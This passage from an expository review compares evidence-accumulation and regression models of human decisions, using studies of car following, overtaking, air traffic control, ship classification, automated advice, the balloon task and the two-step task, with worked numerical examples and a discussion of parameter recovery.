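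Fitting these models to all 336 responses would have taken too much computing, so the researchers calculated one average looming curve for each of the nine situations and kept only the 133 responses in which the driver's speed and following distance were close to average. They scored the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which favours a close fit and penalises each parameter, with lower scores being better.

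| Model | AIC with image growth | AIC with relative looming |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 520.3 | 493.7 |
| Accumulator | 436.1 | 427.4 |
| Accumulator with brake lights | 427.1 | 424.1 |

The 66-point gap between the threshold and accumulator models is very large by the usual standards. Brake lights helped much less, and relative looming beat plain image growth in every row. The threshold model also predicted braking too late when the lead car slowed gently from high speed and too early when the lead car slowed hard from low speed.

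However, some of the accumulator's advantage over the threshold model probably came from the constant M and not from accumulated looming. In the accumulator for relative looming, the best-fitting M was −0.625, so the total rises by 0.625 every second even if the car ahead is not looming. With that value, a K of 3.25, no noise, and the average speed and distance for gentle braking from high speed, the model has the driver braking after about 1.3 seconds, and the constant supplies about four fifths of the total. The total in that situation therefore depends mostly on the time since the car ahead began to brake. The threshold model had no such constant, nor even a fixed delay for moving the foot.

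The researchers then applied the best accumulator, which used relative looming and brake lights, to all 336 responses, 203 of them new to the model, this time calculating a separate looming curve for each response. The regression did better. Its AIC was 1304.3 against 1386.3 for the accumulator, and its average squared error was 0.12 against 0.18, equivalent to typical errors of about 0.35 and 0.42 seconds. The AIC result is more striking because AIC scores the whole predicted distribution. The regression had the better AIC even though it assumes that response times scatter symmetrically and equally widely in every situation, whereas the accumulator predicts lopsided distributions that differ between situations.

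The accumulator model's worst prediction errors came outside the range of the data it was fitted to. Three involved drivers following only 0.3 to 0.8 seconds behind, for whom its predictions were narrow and wrong. Two were for slow responses by drivers about three seconds behind. Proponents expect process models to predict well in such conditions.

The comparison favoured the regression, however. The regression was fitted to all 336 responses, and its error is so close to the scatter left over within drivers that it must have used each driver's own baseline. The accumulator had one set of parameters for all drivers, estimated from only 133 responses. Without the individual baselines, the regression's squared error would be about 0.155, only a little below the accumulator's 0.18. A fair test, which Xue and colleagues did not run, would fit both models to the same 133 responses and compare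 their forecasts of the other 203. They conclude that the accumulator is still worth having because it gives a better understanding of how drivers respond. It may, but only if the model is right, and its forecasts did not add to the evidence that it is.

### A worked example of braking

A small calculation shows why accumulators and thresholds disagree, and also how little the disagreement can prove. Two cars travel at the same speed, 30 metres apart. The car in front brakes at a constant rate a. After t seconds it has lost a·t of its speed, so the closing speed is a·t, and the distance has shrunk to

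D = 30 − a·t²/2

Relative looming is roughly the closing speed divided by the distance, a·t/D. Suppose the driver behind adds this up from the moment the lead car starts braking. The closing speed is simply the rate at which D falls, so the running total at any moment is

ln(30 / D)

If the driver brakes when the total reaches 0.2, D is then 30 · e^(−0.2), or 24.56 metres. The gap has shrunk by 5.44 metres, which takes √(2 × 5.44 / a) seconds. That is 2.33 seconds when a is 2 m/s² (gentle braking) and 1.35 seconds when a is 6 m/s² (hard braking).

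The table compares this driver with one who brakes as soon as relative looming reaches 0.25 per second, and with one who has a fixed reaction time of 1.8 seconds.

| Rule | Lead car brakes at 2 m/s² | Lead car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Add up relative looming to 0.2 | 2.33 s | 1.35 s |
| Brake when relative looming reaches 0.25 per second | 2.78 s | 1.10 s |
| Fixed reaction time | 1.80 s | 1.80 s |

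The fixed reaction time is the only rule that ignores urgency. If drivers follow the accumulation rule but a researcher fits a looming threshold to their responses, the best single threshold will predict responses that are too late for gentle braking and too early for hard braking. Xue and colleagues found this pattern of errors and offer it as further support for accumulation.

The accumulation rule is also a threshold rule, but on a different quantity. The total ln(30/D) depends only on the current distance and the starting distance, so it reaches 0.2 when the gap has shrunk by 18%, whatever the braking rate. Because the size of the lead car's image is roughly proportional to 1/D, the car then looks 22% larger than it did at the start. A driver who remembers how big the car looked, and brakes when it looks 22% bigger, would respond at 2.33 and 1.35 seconds without accumulating anything.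 The same holds for other cues, since adding up a rate of change always gives the total change. Showing that an accumulator outperforms a threshold on momentary looming therefore rules out only that threshold, and leaves many others possible.

In principle, the spread of response times could distinguish the two explanations. If the driver's only error is a small misjudgement of how much the image has grown, response times should spread about 1.7 times as widely under gentle braking as under hard braking, because the image grows more slowly and the same misjudgement changes the response time by more. If noise accumulates along with the evidence, it also grows with the square root of the time spent, and the ratio is about 2.3. Xue and colleagues had 11 to 19 responses in each of their nine situations, and drivers differ for many other reasons, so they could hardly have distinguished these two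 ratios.

An experiment that hid the lead car for a second while it braked would distinguish the two rules much more clearly. A driver who compares sizes would brake as soon as the car reappeared looking 22% bigger, while a driver who accumulates looming would have missed a second of evidence and would brake later.

### Accumulation and thresholds in other experiments

In their review of 28 publications, Bontje and colleagues found seven that compared accumulation with a fixed perceptual threshold. Five favour accumulation, including the one by Xue and colleagues. One finds a partial improvement, and one, a study of pedestrians by Tian and colleagues (2025), favours the threshold.

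The majority of five out of seven is weaker than it sounds, because only three of the five studies fitted both kinds of model to the same data. The other two compared the pattern of responses with what each account would predict. Goodridge and colleagues (2023), for instance, found that the timing of drivers' steering corrections depended on how fast the error was growing, which accumulation predicts and a fixed threshold on the error does not. But by the argument above, a driver who notices how far the error has grown over some period would show a similar dependence.

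The five papers are also not independent of one another. Two analyse the same car-following data, and the other three share an author, Gustav Markkula, who also co-wrote the left-turn study and the review. At least one of the five describes its evidence, on when drivers adjust their steering, as only tentatively favouring accumulation.

Durrani and Lee (2023) probably have the strongest result of these studies, because their accumulation model predicted response times left out of the fitting better than the thresholds of an established car-following model did. They found no measurable effect of brake lights, whereas Xue and colleagues had estimated a large effect, although including it barely improved their model's fit. Brake lights come on just as looming begins, so ordinary car-following data cannot easily separate their effects.

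Together, these experiments give good evidence against fixed reaction times and against thresholds on momentary looming. Drivers respond to how a situation develops over time, and a model that ignores this will mispredict when they respond. The evidence that drivers do this by adding up noisy samples is weaker.

### Do the boundaries shrink?

Zgonnikov and colleagues concluded from their left-turn experiment that drivers settle for less evidence as the oncoming car gets closer. This conclusion has not held up well in later experiments from the same research group.

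Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2023), in *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking*, modelled 1,758 simulator decisions on whether to overtake a slow vehicle with a car approaching in the opposite lane. They compared eight accumulation models, all with a shrinking boundary, so they did not test whether a fixed boundary would do as well. The model they chose reproduced all six patterns they were looking for, but its boundary hardly shrank. With the fitted values, an oncoming car 220 metres away that closes at 40 metres per second lowers the boundary by only about an eighth in two seconds.

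Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024), in *In the driver's mind*, ran a new overtaking experiment with 30 drivers. The oncoming car started 240 or 280 metres and six or ten seconds away. Regressions on these data produced ten findings, including that drivers overtook more often when the gap was longer and took longer to decide to stay than to go. The researchers then checked which of four accumulation models, this time including fixed boundaries, reproduced all ten. The 2023 model reproduced seven. The same model with a fixed boundary reproduced all ten with one parameter fewer, and it also described the 2023 data better.

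The drift probably explains why a fixed boundary could account for response times that rose with time-to-arrival in the new experiment, when it could not do so in the left-turn data. If the drift were constant, a fixed boundary would give faster "go" decisions at longer gaps. But the drift falls as the oncoming car approaches, and it falls faster when the car is closing quickly. With the fitted values for a car 240 metres away, it drops by about 1.1 per second if the car is six seconds off and by 0.7 if it is ten seconds off. At the shorter gap, drivers go only if they decide quickly, before the evidence turns against going. At the longer gap, some drivers also decide to go later, which raises the average response time. So "go" decisions can take longer at longer gaps without any change in caution. The same effect should have occurred in the left turns, but it was evidently too weak there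 to account for the data.

In the best model for overtaking, the starting point also depended on the driver's own speed, so that faster drivers leaned towards overtaking from the start. Mohammad and colleagues argue that cognitive models, unlike statistical ones, allow "exploration into why drivers accept gaps". The starting point shows how easily that exploration can mislead, because the experimenters randomised the oncoming car but the drivers chose their own speed. Some drivers may have driven faster because they already intended to overtake. The regression weight on speed has the same weakness, and describing the effect in mental terms does not remove it.

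The third test again used left turns. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, had 19 drivers stop behind a truck, which then pulled away to reveal an oncoming automated car 80 metres away. The car kept its speed, sped up, slowed down, or made a "nudge", a change of speed that it reversed a second later. This time drivers pressed a button on the steering wheel when they decided to wait, so the experiment recorded response times for both turning and waiting.

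The effect that had motivated the shrinking boundary did not reappear. When the oncoming car kept a constant speed, as it always had in the earlier experiment, there was no evidence that drivers took longer to go if the car was further away in time. The researchers compared eight models by the Bayesian information criterion, which works like AIC but penalises each parameter more heavily. The best model had a fixed boundary and a score of 4610. Letting its boundary shrink worsened the score to 4622. With this amount of data, the penalty for two extra parameters adds about 15 points, so the shrinking boundary barely improved the fit.

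A starting point two thirds of the way from neutral to the "go" boundary did improve the fit, by about 440 points. The researchers suggest that drivers were predisposed to go because their instructions told them to turn left every time. The bias may also partly reflect the use of a button for "wait" responses, which the researchers had worried about earlier. "Wait" responses came about a second later than "go" responses, and the model assumed the same non-decision time for both. If finding and pressing the button takes longer than pressing a pedal, the model has few ways to account for the difference other than a bias towards going. A slow button press is unlikely to explain a whole second, but it could well inflate the bias.

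Experiments by other groups give mixed support for a shrinking boundary. According to Bontje and colleagues, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that a shrinking boundary fitted pedestrians' crossing decisions better than a fixed one. Two further studies, of pedestrians crossing and of drivers at yellow lights, estimated a separate boundary for each situation and found that people needed the least evidence at intermediate times-to-arrival and more at both extremes. None of the shrinking boundaries in the reviewed models can produce that U shape. Modellers can also represent urgency in other ways, such as amplifying the evidence as time runs out, and these can give results much like those of a shrinking boundary.

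### Forecasting a manoeuvre left out of the fit

Of these experiments, the nudging experiment provides the best evidence for the practical advantage that proponents of process models claim, which is that the models can predict responses to untested manoeuvres. The regression on drivers' choices gave each of the car's manoeuvres its own coefficient. A car that slowed by 4 metres per second and then recovered its speed raised the log-odds of going by 0.50 compared with a constant-speed car, while the reverse nudge had no clear effect. These coefficients describe the tested manoeuvres accurately but cannot predict the effect of others. An accumulation model can take any speed profile, calculate the time-to-arrival and distance at each moment, and simulate the decision.

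Zgonnikov and colleagues tested this by fitting the models only to the constant-speed, speeding-up and slowing-down conditions, and then forecasting both nudges. The chosen model correctly forecast how the two nudges would change the share of drivers who went, and came close on how long they took to go. Its clearest error was on decisions to wait in response to the slowing nudge, which it forecast 0.3 to 0.4 seconds later than the actual average of 1.6 seconds. At the longer time-to-arrival it also forecast two separate clusters of decision times for waiting, with some drivers deciding early and others only after the car had sped up again. Real drivers' times formed a single cluster, and drivers often committed to waiting early, when the evidence for it was still fairly weak.

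The test had limits. The nudges fell between the manoeuvres in the fitting data, so the model was interpolating more than extrapolating. In 30% of "go" decisions, the driver was already pressing the accelerator before the car came into view. These decisions had no usable response time, so the researchers had to exclude them from the modelling, although they may well have been the ones with the strongest tendency to go. A regression on, for example, the gap one second into the manoeuvre could also have made predictions for the nudges, but nobody has reported how accurate they would have been.

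## Air traffic control, ship surveillance and laboratory sequential decisions

In air traffic control and ship surveillance experiments, people watch a screen for aircraft on conflicting courses or for suspicious ships, making hundreds of decisions an hour and pressing a key for each one. These experiments provide a known right answer, response times for both responses, and many responses per person, which the left-turn experiments mostly lacked. Researchers can use such data to investigate why someone has slowed down, and a process model should be more useful for this than a regression.

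### Two ways to slow down

A controller judging whether two aircraft will come too close might take longer than usual because the evidence reaching her is poorer (a lower drift) or because she wants more of it before she commits (a more distant boundary). The formulas given earlier for choice probability and average decision time show how the effects of these two changes differ. The numbers are invented, and positive drift is towards the correct answer.

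| | Boundary (a) | Drift (v) | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 1.5 | 0.7 | 89% | 1.68 s |
| Poorer evidence | 1.5 | 0.5 | 82% | 1.91 s |
| More caution | 1.64 | 0.7 | 91% | 1.91 s |
| Poorer evidence, told to hurry | 1.39 | 0.5 | 80% | 1.68 s |
| Poorer evidence and more caution | 2.1 | 0.5 | 89% | 3.28 s |

Poorer evidence and extra caution each delay the controller's decision by about a quarter of a second. If caution is the cause, a supervisor can ask her to decide sooner, and her accuracy returns to its normal 89%. If poorer evidence is the cause, the same request restores her speed but leaves her making twice as many errors as on a normal day, so she needs a clearer display or less to do at once.

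In this simple case, regressions on accuracy and response time would be enough to distinguish the two causes, because one cause lowers accuracy and the other raises it. The case in the last row is harder because the controller compensates for poor evidence by waiting for more, which leaves her accuracy unchanged. A regression on accuracy would show no effect, and a regression on response time would show a large one that looks like pure caution. An accumulation model would detect both the poorer evidence and the greater caution, assuming for now that its drift measures the quality of evidence and its boundary measures caution.

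### Braking while talking

In Ratcliff and Strayer's braking task, the driver can only brake, so the task yields no accuracy data. Nineteen students followed a pace car on a simulated freeway over four days. The pace car braked 40 times in each 18-minute drive. During some drives the students talked on a hands-free phone about subjects they had said interested them.

Talking on the phone raised the average braking time from 1.06 to 1.19 seconds, and the increase was largest for slow responses. The 10th percentile rose from 0.73 to 0.77 seconds and the 90th percentile from 1.55 to 1.80. The process model is meant to show where the delay arises.

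In the fitted one-boundary model, about 0.03 seconds of the delay came from non-decision time. The rest appeared as a 15% fall in drift, but only because Ratcliff and Strayer fixed the boundary at the same value in both conditions. Only the ratios of this model's parameters can be estimated, so an unchanged drift with a boundary 18% further away would fit equally well.

Other evidence is mixed. Earlier experiments found that drivers on the phone were half as likely to recognise objects they had looked at, and that their brains responded less to brake lights, both of which suggest poorer processing. But drivers on the phone also leave a longer gap to the car ahead, which suggests caution. Ratcliff and Strayer mostly favour poorer processing because of the recognition and brain data. The later review by Boag and colleagues cites the same single-boundary analysis of braking during conversation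 as evidence of lower accumulation rates and, some pages later, as evidence of higher boundaries. A single-boundary model can't establish either reading.

Ratcliff and Strayer suggest using a task with two responses, and *Cognitive Workload Measurement and Modeling Under Divided Attention* (Castro, Strayer and colleagues, 2019) does roughly this. It uses the detection response task, an international standard for measuring mental workload in which drivers respond to an occasional signal, and adds a version that requires a choice. According to the review, drivers who counted backwards by threes while steering accumulated evidence about the signal more slowly and set higher boundaries. So both explanations of the phone data may be partly right, although a driver may well treat an artificial signal with less urgency than a braking car.

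### Classifying ships with something to remember

The studies of ships and aircraft use a different accumulation model, the linear ballistic accumulator. Each possible answer has its own running total, which starts at a random low level and rises at a constant rate that varies randomly between decisions. The model chooses the answer whose total reaches its boundary first, and each answer can have a different boundary. The difference between the rates for the right and wrong answers corresponds to the drift.

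Palada, Neal and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the causes of adapting, and failing to adapt, to time pressure*, had participants monitor the sea as if through the camera of an unmanned aircraft. Ships crossed a noisy screen, and participants classified each one as a target if it had enough features such as cranes and masts. With up to five ships on screen, participants lowered their boundaries and still answered nearly all of them. When they had only six seconds per screen, they recognised target ships at about chance level, while their accuracy on other ships held up.

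In the fitted model, this collapse occurred because the total for the wrong answer rose much faster when a target was on the screen. That makes sense, because an observer must find enough features to call a ship a target, and a hurried observer misses some. Asking such an observer to be more careful would not help much, since six seconds is too little time for that.

*Prospective memory in the red zone* (Strickland, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment that stayed below that limit, with three ships every nine seconds. A ship was a target if it had at least four of seven features. In some blocks participants also had to remember to click differently on any ship that carried both a lifeboat and a flag. Psychologists call remembering a deferred action prospective memory, and failures of prospective memory are a common source of error in air traffic control. The analysis covered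 35 students who classified about 1,500 ships each.

Having something to remember slowed participants even on ships that lacked the lifeboat and flag. It also cut their accuracy on ordinary target ships by seven percentage points in the first session and by about one point in the second. Both causes of slowing appeared in the fitted model. For ordinary targets, the rate towards the right answer fell from 2.48 to 2.32, and in the first session the boundary for answering "target" rose from 2.00 to 2.32. Strickland and colleagues used ablation, removing one change at a time from the fitted model to see how much of the slowdown remained. The full model produced 104% of the observed slowdown on target ships. It produced 54% without the change in rates and 39% without the change in boundaries, so each cause contributed roughly half.

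In earlier experiments with simple tasks, such as telling words from non-words, the slowdown appeared to come almost entirely from higher boundaries. The results probably differ because simple tasks leave attention to spare. An employer who relied on those experiments would conclude that remembering an extra instruction makes people more cautious without impairing their processing, which seems to be false for a demanding job.

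The model also helped identify what improved participants' memory for the deferred task. Raising the boundary for ordinary answers gives the deferred response more time to reach its own boundary first. But when a ship carried a lifeboat and a flag, the rate of accumulation towards the ordinary answer also dropped, from 2.32 to 0.61 for target ships. With both adjustments removed, the model predicted 59% of the observed accuracy on the deferred task for these ships. Restoring only the higher boundaries brought this to 65%, and restoring only the drop in rates brought it to 95%. The extra caution therefore slowed responses but did little for memory, which could not be worked out from the average times alone.

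These percentages divide up the behaviour within one fitted model, so they are only as reliable as that model. It had 29 free parameters for each person, including a separate rate for most combinations of ship type, answer and condition, and Strickland and colleagues describe it as a measurement model. Its close fit is therefore weak evidence for the process by the standard of Jarecki and colleagues. The model's one real constraint was that the boundaries could not depend on the type of ship, because a participant who already knew the type would have nothing left to decide. Simpler versions that allowed only the rates or only the boundaries to change also fitted worse, even after a penalty for complexity that favoured them.

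### Aircraft conflicts against the clock

Two studies of simulated air traffic control varied time pressure as well as the deferred task, an action that participants had to remember to perform later. Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive control and capacity for prospective memory in complex dynamic environments*, found that participants with a deferred task raised their boundaries for judging conflicts, but by less when time was short. Time pressure and the deferred task each led participants to increase the total attention they gave to the work. Once the demands exceeded their capacity, they took attention from one task for the other, and the conflict judgements used resources that the deferred task needed.

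A companion study, *Strategic attention and decision control support prospective memory*, separated how much attention people apply from how well they direct it. In the model, the amount is how fast all the totals rise together, and the quality is how much faster the right answer's total rises than the wrong one's. Participants under time pressure applied more attention but directed it less well, and they directed it better on whichever task had the higher priority.

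According to the 2023 review, waiting for more evidence helped participants carry out the deferred action, but under tight deadlines it also led them to leave many more aircraft pairs unanswered, at a rate that would be unacceptable in real control rooms. A regression could represent this as an interaction between deadline and memory load. The accumulation model explains the interaction, because a delay of a few tenths of a second is harmless until it pushes the slowest decisions past the deadline. The model could also forecast how many pairs would go unanswered at an untested deadline, but only if people kept the same boundaries, and these experiments found that people change them when the deadline changes.

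### Advice from a machine

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, studied how a computer's recommendation affects the process of making a decision. Their 24 participants, mostly students, each judged whether 2,400 pairs of aircraft were in conflict, meaning that the two would pass within five nautical miles of each other. The aircraft in each pair flew at the same altitude on paths that crossed at right angles, and participants had eight seconds to answer. For half of the pairs, they had an automated aid that was right 90% of the time, about as often as participants were on their own. The payment scheme penalised accepting wrong advice far more than rejecting right advice.

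| | Accuracy with advice | Accuracy without | Time for correct answers, with advice | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Aid wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

Good advice made participants more accurate but no faster, and bad advice made them both less accurate and slower. In the fitted model, advice mainly slowed evidence accumulation towards the answer that contradicted it. It only slightly sped up accumulation towards the recommended answer and barely moved the boundaries.

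An invented example shows how one mechanism can produce all of these results. Suppose a person gives whichever answer first reaches 2 units of evidence. Evidence for the right answer builds at 1 unit a second, so that answer takes 2 seconds. Evidence for the wrong answer usually builds more slowly, but its rate varies from trial to trial. Correct advice slows the evidence for the wrong answer, so the person gives that answer less often, but the right answer still takes 2 seconds. Wrong advice slows the evidence for the right answer instead. If its rate falls to 0.8 units a second, the right answer takes 2.5 seconds and the person gives it less often.

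The advice mainly slowed the answer it contradicted, which matters for safety because slowing one answer cannot by itself trigger the other. Participants still had to take in information about the aircraft before they could respond. If the advice had mainly sped up the recommended answer, participants could in principle have decided with hardly a look at the screen. They would also have responded faster when the aid was right, so the aid could have relieved time pressure. Strickland and colleagues warn that an imperfect aid of this kind may instead increase time pressure, since people who disagree with it need more time.

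A speed-up would have counted against the mechanism, but the raw response times show none. Strickland and colleagues recommend looking for the same pattern in field studies that have too few decisions for modelling. They also checked whether the advice shifted the boundaries instead, and found no support for that. Their model gave each participant the same non-decision time with and without the aid, which is a weakness because reading the advice presumably takes time. That time could have hidden some of the speed-up from agreeing with the machine, so the true effect of good advice on the recommended answer may be larger than estimated.

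Strickland and colleagues predicted that people would accumulate evidence directly from an aid they knew to be better than themselves. *Automated decision aids*, a 2023 follow-up using the same conflict task, varied the aid's reliability. Participants used unreliable aids mainly as advisors, but with reliable ones they added the advice itself to the evidence for an answer, as predicted. Those who did this more also reported more trust in the aid. A model fitted to decisions with one aid will therefore poorly forecast decisions with a much better aid unless it includes a rule for how trust changes the rates of evidence accumulation.

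Recent studies of drivers use regressions to try to supply rules of this kind. Sheng, He and Zhang (2026) study takeovers, in which a driver has to take control back from an automated car. They combine a hierarchical regression with a drift-diffusion model to describe how the driver, the system and the surroundings together shape the decision. This makes the choice between the two kinds of model less stark, since the regression describes what changes the diffusion model's parameters, which that model turns into choices and response times.

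### Pumping up a balloon

The ship and aircraft models do not account for the outcomes of earlier decisions, although in much of life these outcomes affect later decisions. A driver who has got through a short gap without trouble, for example, may accept a shorter one next time. Psychologists study this with laboratory tasks in which earlier outcomes shape later choices.

In the balloon task, a participant pumps up a balloon on a computer screen. Each pump adds a few cents to a temporary pot, which the participant can bank at any time but loses if the balloon bursts first. In the standard version, the balloon is equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 128, so a person who plans to make n pumps succeeds with probability 1 − n/128. Expected earnings are highest at 64 pumps, but most people stop far earlier. The usual score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst,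 and it correlates with the risks people report taking with drugs, health and safety.

Two people can have the same score on the balloon task for different reasons. In 2005 Thomas Wallsten, Timothy Pleskac and Carl Lejuez compared process models that differed in whether people think the chance of bursting stays constant or rises with each pump, whether they learn from earlier balloons, and whether they choose a target number of pumps before they start or reconsider at every pump. In the best model, people wrongly believed that the chance of bursting was constant, updated their estimate of it after each balloon, and chose a target in advance.

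The target follows from a short calculation. If each pump bursts the balloon with probability p, a plan of n pumps succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Let the value of the winnings grow as n^γ, where a γ below 1 means that extra money matters less and less. The product of value and probability is greatest at

n = −γ / ln(1 − p)

The probability of the person pumping then falls along a logistic curve as the count passes this target. Like the left-turn model, this model contains a regression-like curve, but the person's beliefs and values determine the curve's centre.

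A player with γ = 1 who believes that 3% of pumps burst a balloon will aim for 33 pumps, and so will a player with γ = 0.5 who believes the figure is 1.5%. The first is pessimistic, while the second cares less about extra winnings. Suppose both players then see 3 bursts in their next 200 pumps, on balloons with a true burst rate of 1.5% per pump, and that each player's initial belief carries as much weight as 100 earlier pumps. The first player's estimate falls to 2%, and the target rises to about 50. The second player's estimate was already correct, so the target stays at 33. We can tell these players apart by how their pumping changes from balloon to balloon, but not by their average score on the early balloons.

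Wallsten and colleagues found that the parameter for the value of gains was the one that correlated well with risk-taking outside the laboratory. This is more specific than a correlation with the average score, and it suggests that teaching people about the odds might change their behaviour less than one would hope. However, the comparison could only identify the best of the models they had written down. Pleskac and Michael Wershbale later examined response times in the same task and found something that fitting the choices alone had not revealed. People make many pumps quickly, without deliberation, and slow down to think before others, more often as the choice gets harder. The revised model represents those pauses as evidence accumulation and treats the quick pumps as automatic.

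### Planning or habit

The two-step task is the clearest case in this literature of researchers misreading a good fit. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced it in 2011 to find out whether people choose by habit or by planning. Each trial has two stages:

1. The participant chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to room X 70% of the time and to room Y the other 30%. Symbol B does the reverse.
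2. In the room, the participant chooses between two further symbols. Each pays out with its own probability, which changes slowly over the experiment.

Suppose a participant picks A, lands in room Y by the rare route, and wins. In what reinforcement-learning researchers call model-free learning, the participant repeats whatever choice was rewarded and so picks A again. In model-based learning, the participant uses a model of how the rooms are connected and switches to B, because room Y now seems more attractive and B is the better way to get there.

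A regression can detect both habit and planning by predicting whether the participant repeats the first choice from whether the last trial was rewarded and whether the route was common or rare. Habit appears as an effect of reward regardless of route, and planning as an interaction in which a reward encourages repetition after a common route and discourages it after a rare one. Daw and colleagues found both in their 17 participants. They also fitted a process model that combined habit and planning, with a weight of about 0.4 on planning. Many later experiments found the same pattern, and researchers used it to measure how habitual different people were.

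Participants in the two-stage task are usually told that the rare route happens, but not why. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) changed the instructions by embedding the task in a story that gave a reason. Their poster *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018) describes a magic-carpet version played by 21 people and a spaceship version played by 24. These participants made mainly planned choices, with little or no sign of simple habit.

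They proposed that earlier participants may have been planning all along, with a mistaken idea of the task. For example, a planner could seem to act out of habit if they learned a lot from trials that followed the common route but treated whatever happened after a rare route as a fluke and learned only a quarter as much from it. The table gives the chance that this person repeats the first choice, alongside the chances for three others. The numbers assume that the symbols and rooms looked equally good before the last trial.

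| | Common route, reward | Common route, no reward | Rare route, reward | Rare route, no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit only | 62% | 38% | 62% | 38% |
| Planning only | 62% | 38% | 38% | 62% |
| Mixture of habit and planning | 69% | 31% | 45% | 55% |
| Planning, but discounting rare routes | 69% | 31% | 45% | 55% |

The last two rows are identical. In log-odds, after a rewarded common route, the mixture adds 0.3 for habit and 0.5 for planning, for a total of 0.8. After a rewarded rare route, habit still adds 0.3 but planning subtracts 0.5, for a total of −0.2. The mistaken planner gets 0.8 and −0.2 directly, by learning four times as much from common routes. No number of trials of this kind would distinguish the two, because both give the same four probabilities. Longer histories of choices contain more information, but a researcher has to think of the mistaken planner before testing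 for it. Habit-like strategies that track which room has recently given rewards can also look like planning.

The regression coefficients correctly described how often people repeated their choices after each kind of trial, and the regression could also be used to show that the new instructions changed this pattern. The error was in reading one coefficient as habit and another as planning. The process model, a mixture model, shared this error. It specified its mental steps precisely and fitted well, but it assumed that every participant understood the task, so the effects of a misunderstanding could only appear in the weight on habit. Stating the steps did make the error easier to find, because it turned a loose idea about habit into an assumption that researchers could change in a simulation.

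The result with the new instructions shows that participants' beliefs about a task can change the apparent balance between habit and planning. Researchers had mostly not varied those beliefs. The result does not prove that every earlier participant was confused, since a story may also hold people's attention better, and attentive people may plan more. The samples were also small.

Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, used a two-stage task to test whether people learn to plan more when their environment calls for it, and concluded that they do. But an environment that rewards planning also gives people more reason to work out how the task is built, so the shift could partly reflect a better understanding of the rooms and routes. Asking participants to describe the task afterwards, or giving half of them the story, would help to separate more planning from better understanding.

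## Do the fitted parameters measure real mental processes?

In the two-stage task, researchers quite possibly mislabelled a parameter that fitted people's choices well. Drift and boundary could be mislabelled too. A manager who buys a clearer display because a controller's fitted drift has fallen is assuming that drift measures how well the controller takes in information from the screen. The equations do not guarantee that, so researchers have looked for ways to check it.

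### Recovering known values

The most basic check, called parameter recovery, tests the fitting method. Researchers choose values for the drift, boundary and non-decision time, simulate decisions from them, fit the model to those decisions and compare the estimates with the chosen values. If the estimates are far off even when the model generated the data, researchers should not rely on the method's estimates for real people.

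Recovery depends heavily on how many decisions each person makes. A shortcut known as EZ, which assumes a neutral starting point, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It needs only the proportion of correct answers (P) and the mean and variance (V) of the response times. With L for the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(P / (1 − P)), the formulas are

v = [ L · (P − ½ − P(1 − P)L) / V ]^¼

a = L / (2v)

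The non-decision time is whatever remains of the mean response time after subtracting (a/v) · tanh(av).

On a normal day, the imaginary controller in the previous section had a drift of 0.7 and a boundary of 1.5. She was right 89% of the time, and her response times had a variance of 1.63. Putting the accuracy and variance into the formulas recovers the drift and boundary. But in a sample of 50 decisions, her observed accuracy will typically be off by about 4.5 percentage points in either direction, which gives an estimated drift of 0.60 or 0.82. On her bad day the true drift was 0.5, so 50 decisions are barely enough to tell the two days apart. With 200 decisions, the typical range narrows to between 0.65 and 0.76.

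Real data also contain events that the model leaves out. Suppose that the controller loses concentration once in 200 decisions and takes 12 seconds to answer. Her accuracy hardly changes, but the variance of her response times rises to about 2.13. The formulas then give a drift of 0.66, a boundary of 1.60 and a non-decision time of 0.11 seconds instead of the true 0.3. The rare lapses look like poorer perception, more caution and much faster hand movements. Methods that use the whole distribution and discard outliers are less affected by lapses, but an error in one parameter can still offset an error in another. Bontje and colleagues warn that such trade-offs make it hard to attribute an effect to one parameter when observations are few or noisy. The most complex traffic models in their review have about twenty parameters, all fitted at once.

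Parameter recovery can be perfect even when a model is wrong about people, because the simulated data come from the model itself. The model that mixes habit and planning in the two-stage task would presumably have passed a parameter recovery test.

### An instruction to be careful

As argued earlier, fog should lower the drift and hurry should bring the boundaries closer. Psychologists call this matching of one change to one parameter selective influence. An instruction to be careful should therefore move the boundaries apart and leave the drift unchanged.

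Experiments have given mixed results on whether each parameter responds only to the change meant to affect it. In 2002 Roger Ratcliff reported a clean separation of drift, boundary and starting point in a brightness task. In 2004 Andreas Voss, Klaus Rothermund and Jochen Voss had people judge the colour of squares made of green and orange pixels. They varied the difficulty, the caution instructions, the share of each colour and the ease of the hand movement. Each change moved the intended parameter, but more caution also lengthened the estimated non-decision time. In a recognition memory experiment by Nina Arnold and colleagues (2015), instructions about caution had a large effect on the boundary but also changed the drift and the non-decision time.

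A failure of selective influence has two possible explanations. People told to "be accurate" may try harder or check the button before pressing it, in which case the fitted parameters correctly reflect a side effect of the instruction. Alternatively, the model may be assigning part of the extra caution to the wrong parameter. The choices and response times from the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations without a further assumption.

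### Seventeen teams work blind

Modellers who know what an experimenter changed may unintentionally choose the analysis that finds it. Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, prevented this. Twenty psychology students in Basel judged whether a cloud of 120 dots was moving left or right, about 2,800 times each. On hard trials 10% of the dots moved together, and on easy trials 20%. In some blocks the computer flagged only responses slower than 0.8 seconds, and in others it flagged mainly errors. In some blocks one direction was also twice as common as the other, and the students knew which. The researchers intended the difficulty to alter the drift, the feedback to alter the boundary, and the more common direction to alter the starting point.

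They assembled 14 data sets from the recordings. Each compared two conditions that differed in some combination of difficulty, caution and bias, except for one data set in which the conditions did not differ. Seventeen teams of modelling experts received the data without knowing what differed. For each data set, a team had to say which condition, if either, had easier processing, more caution, more bias and a longer non-decision time, which made 56 answers per team. No two teams used the same procedure.

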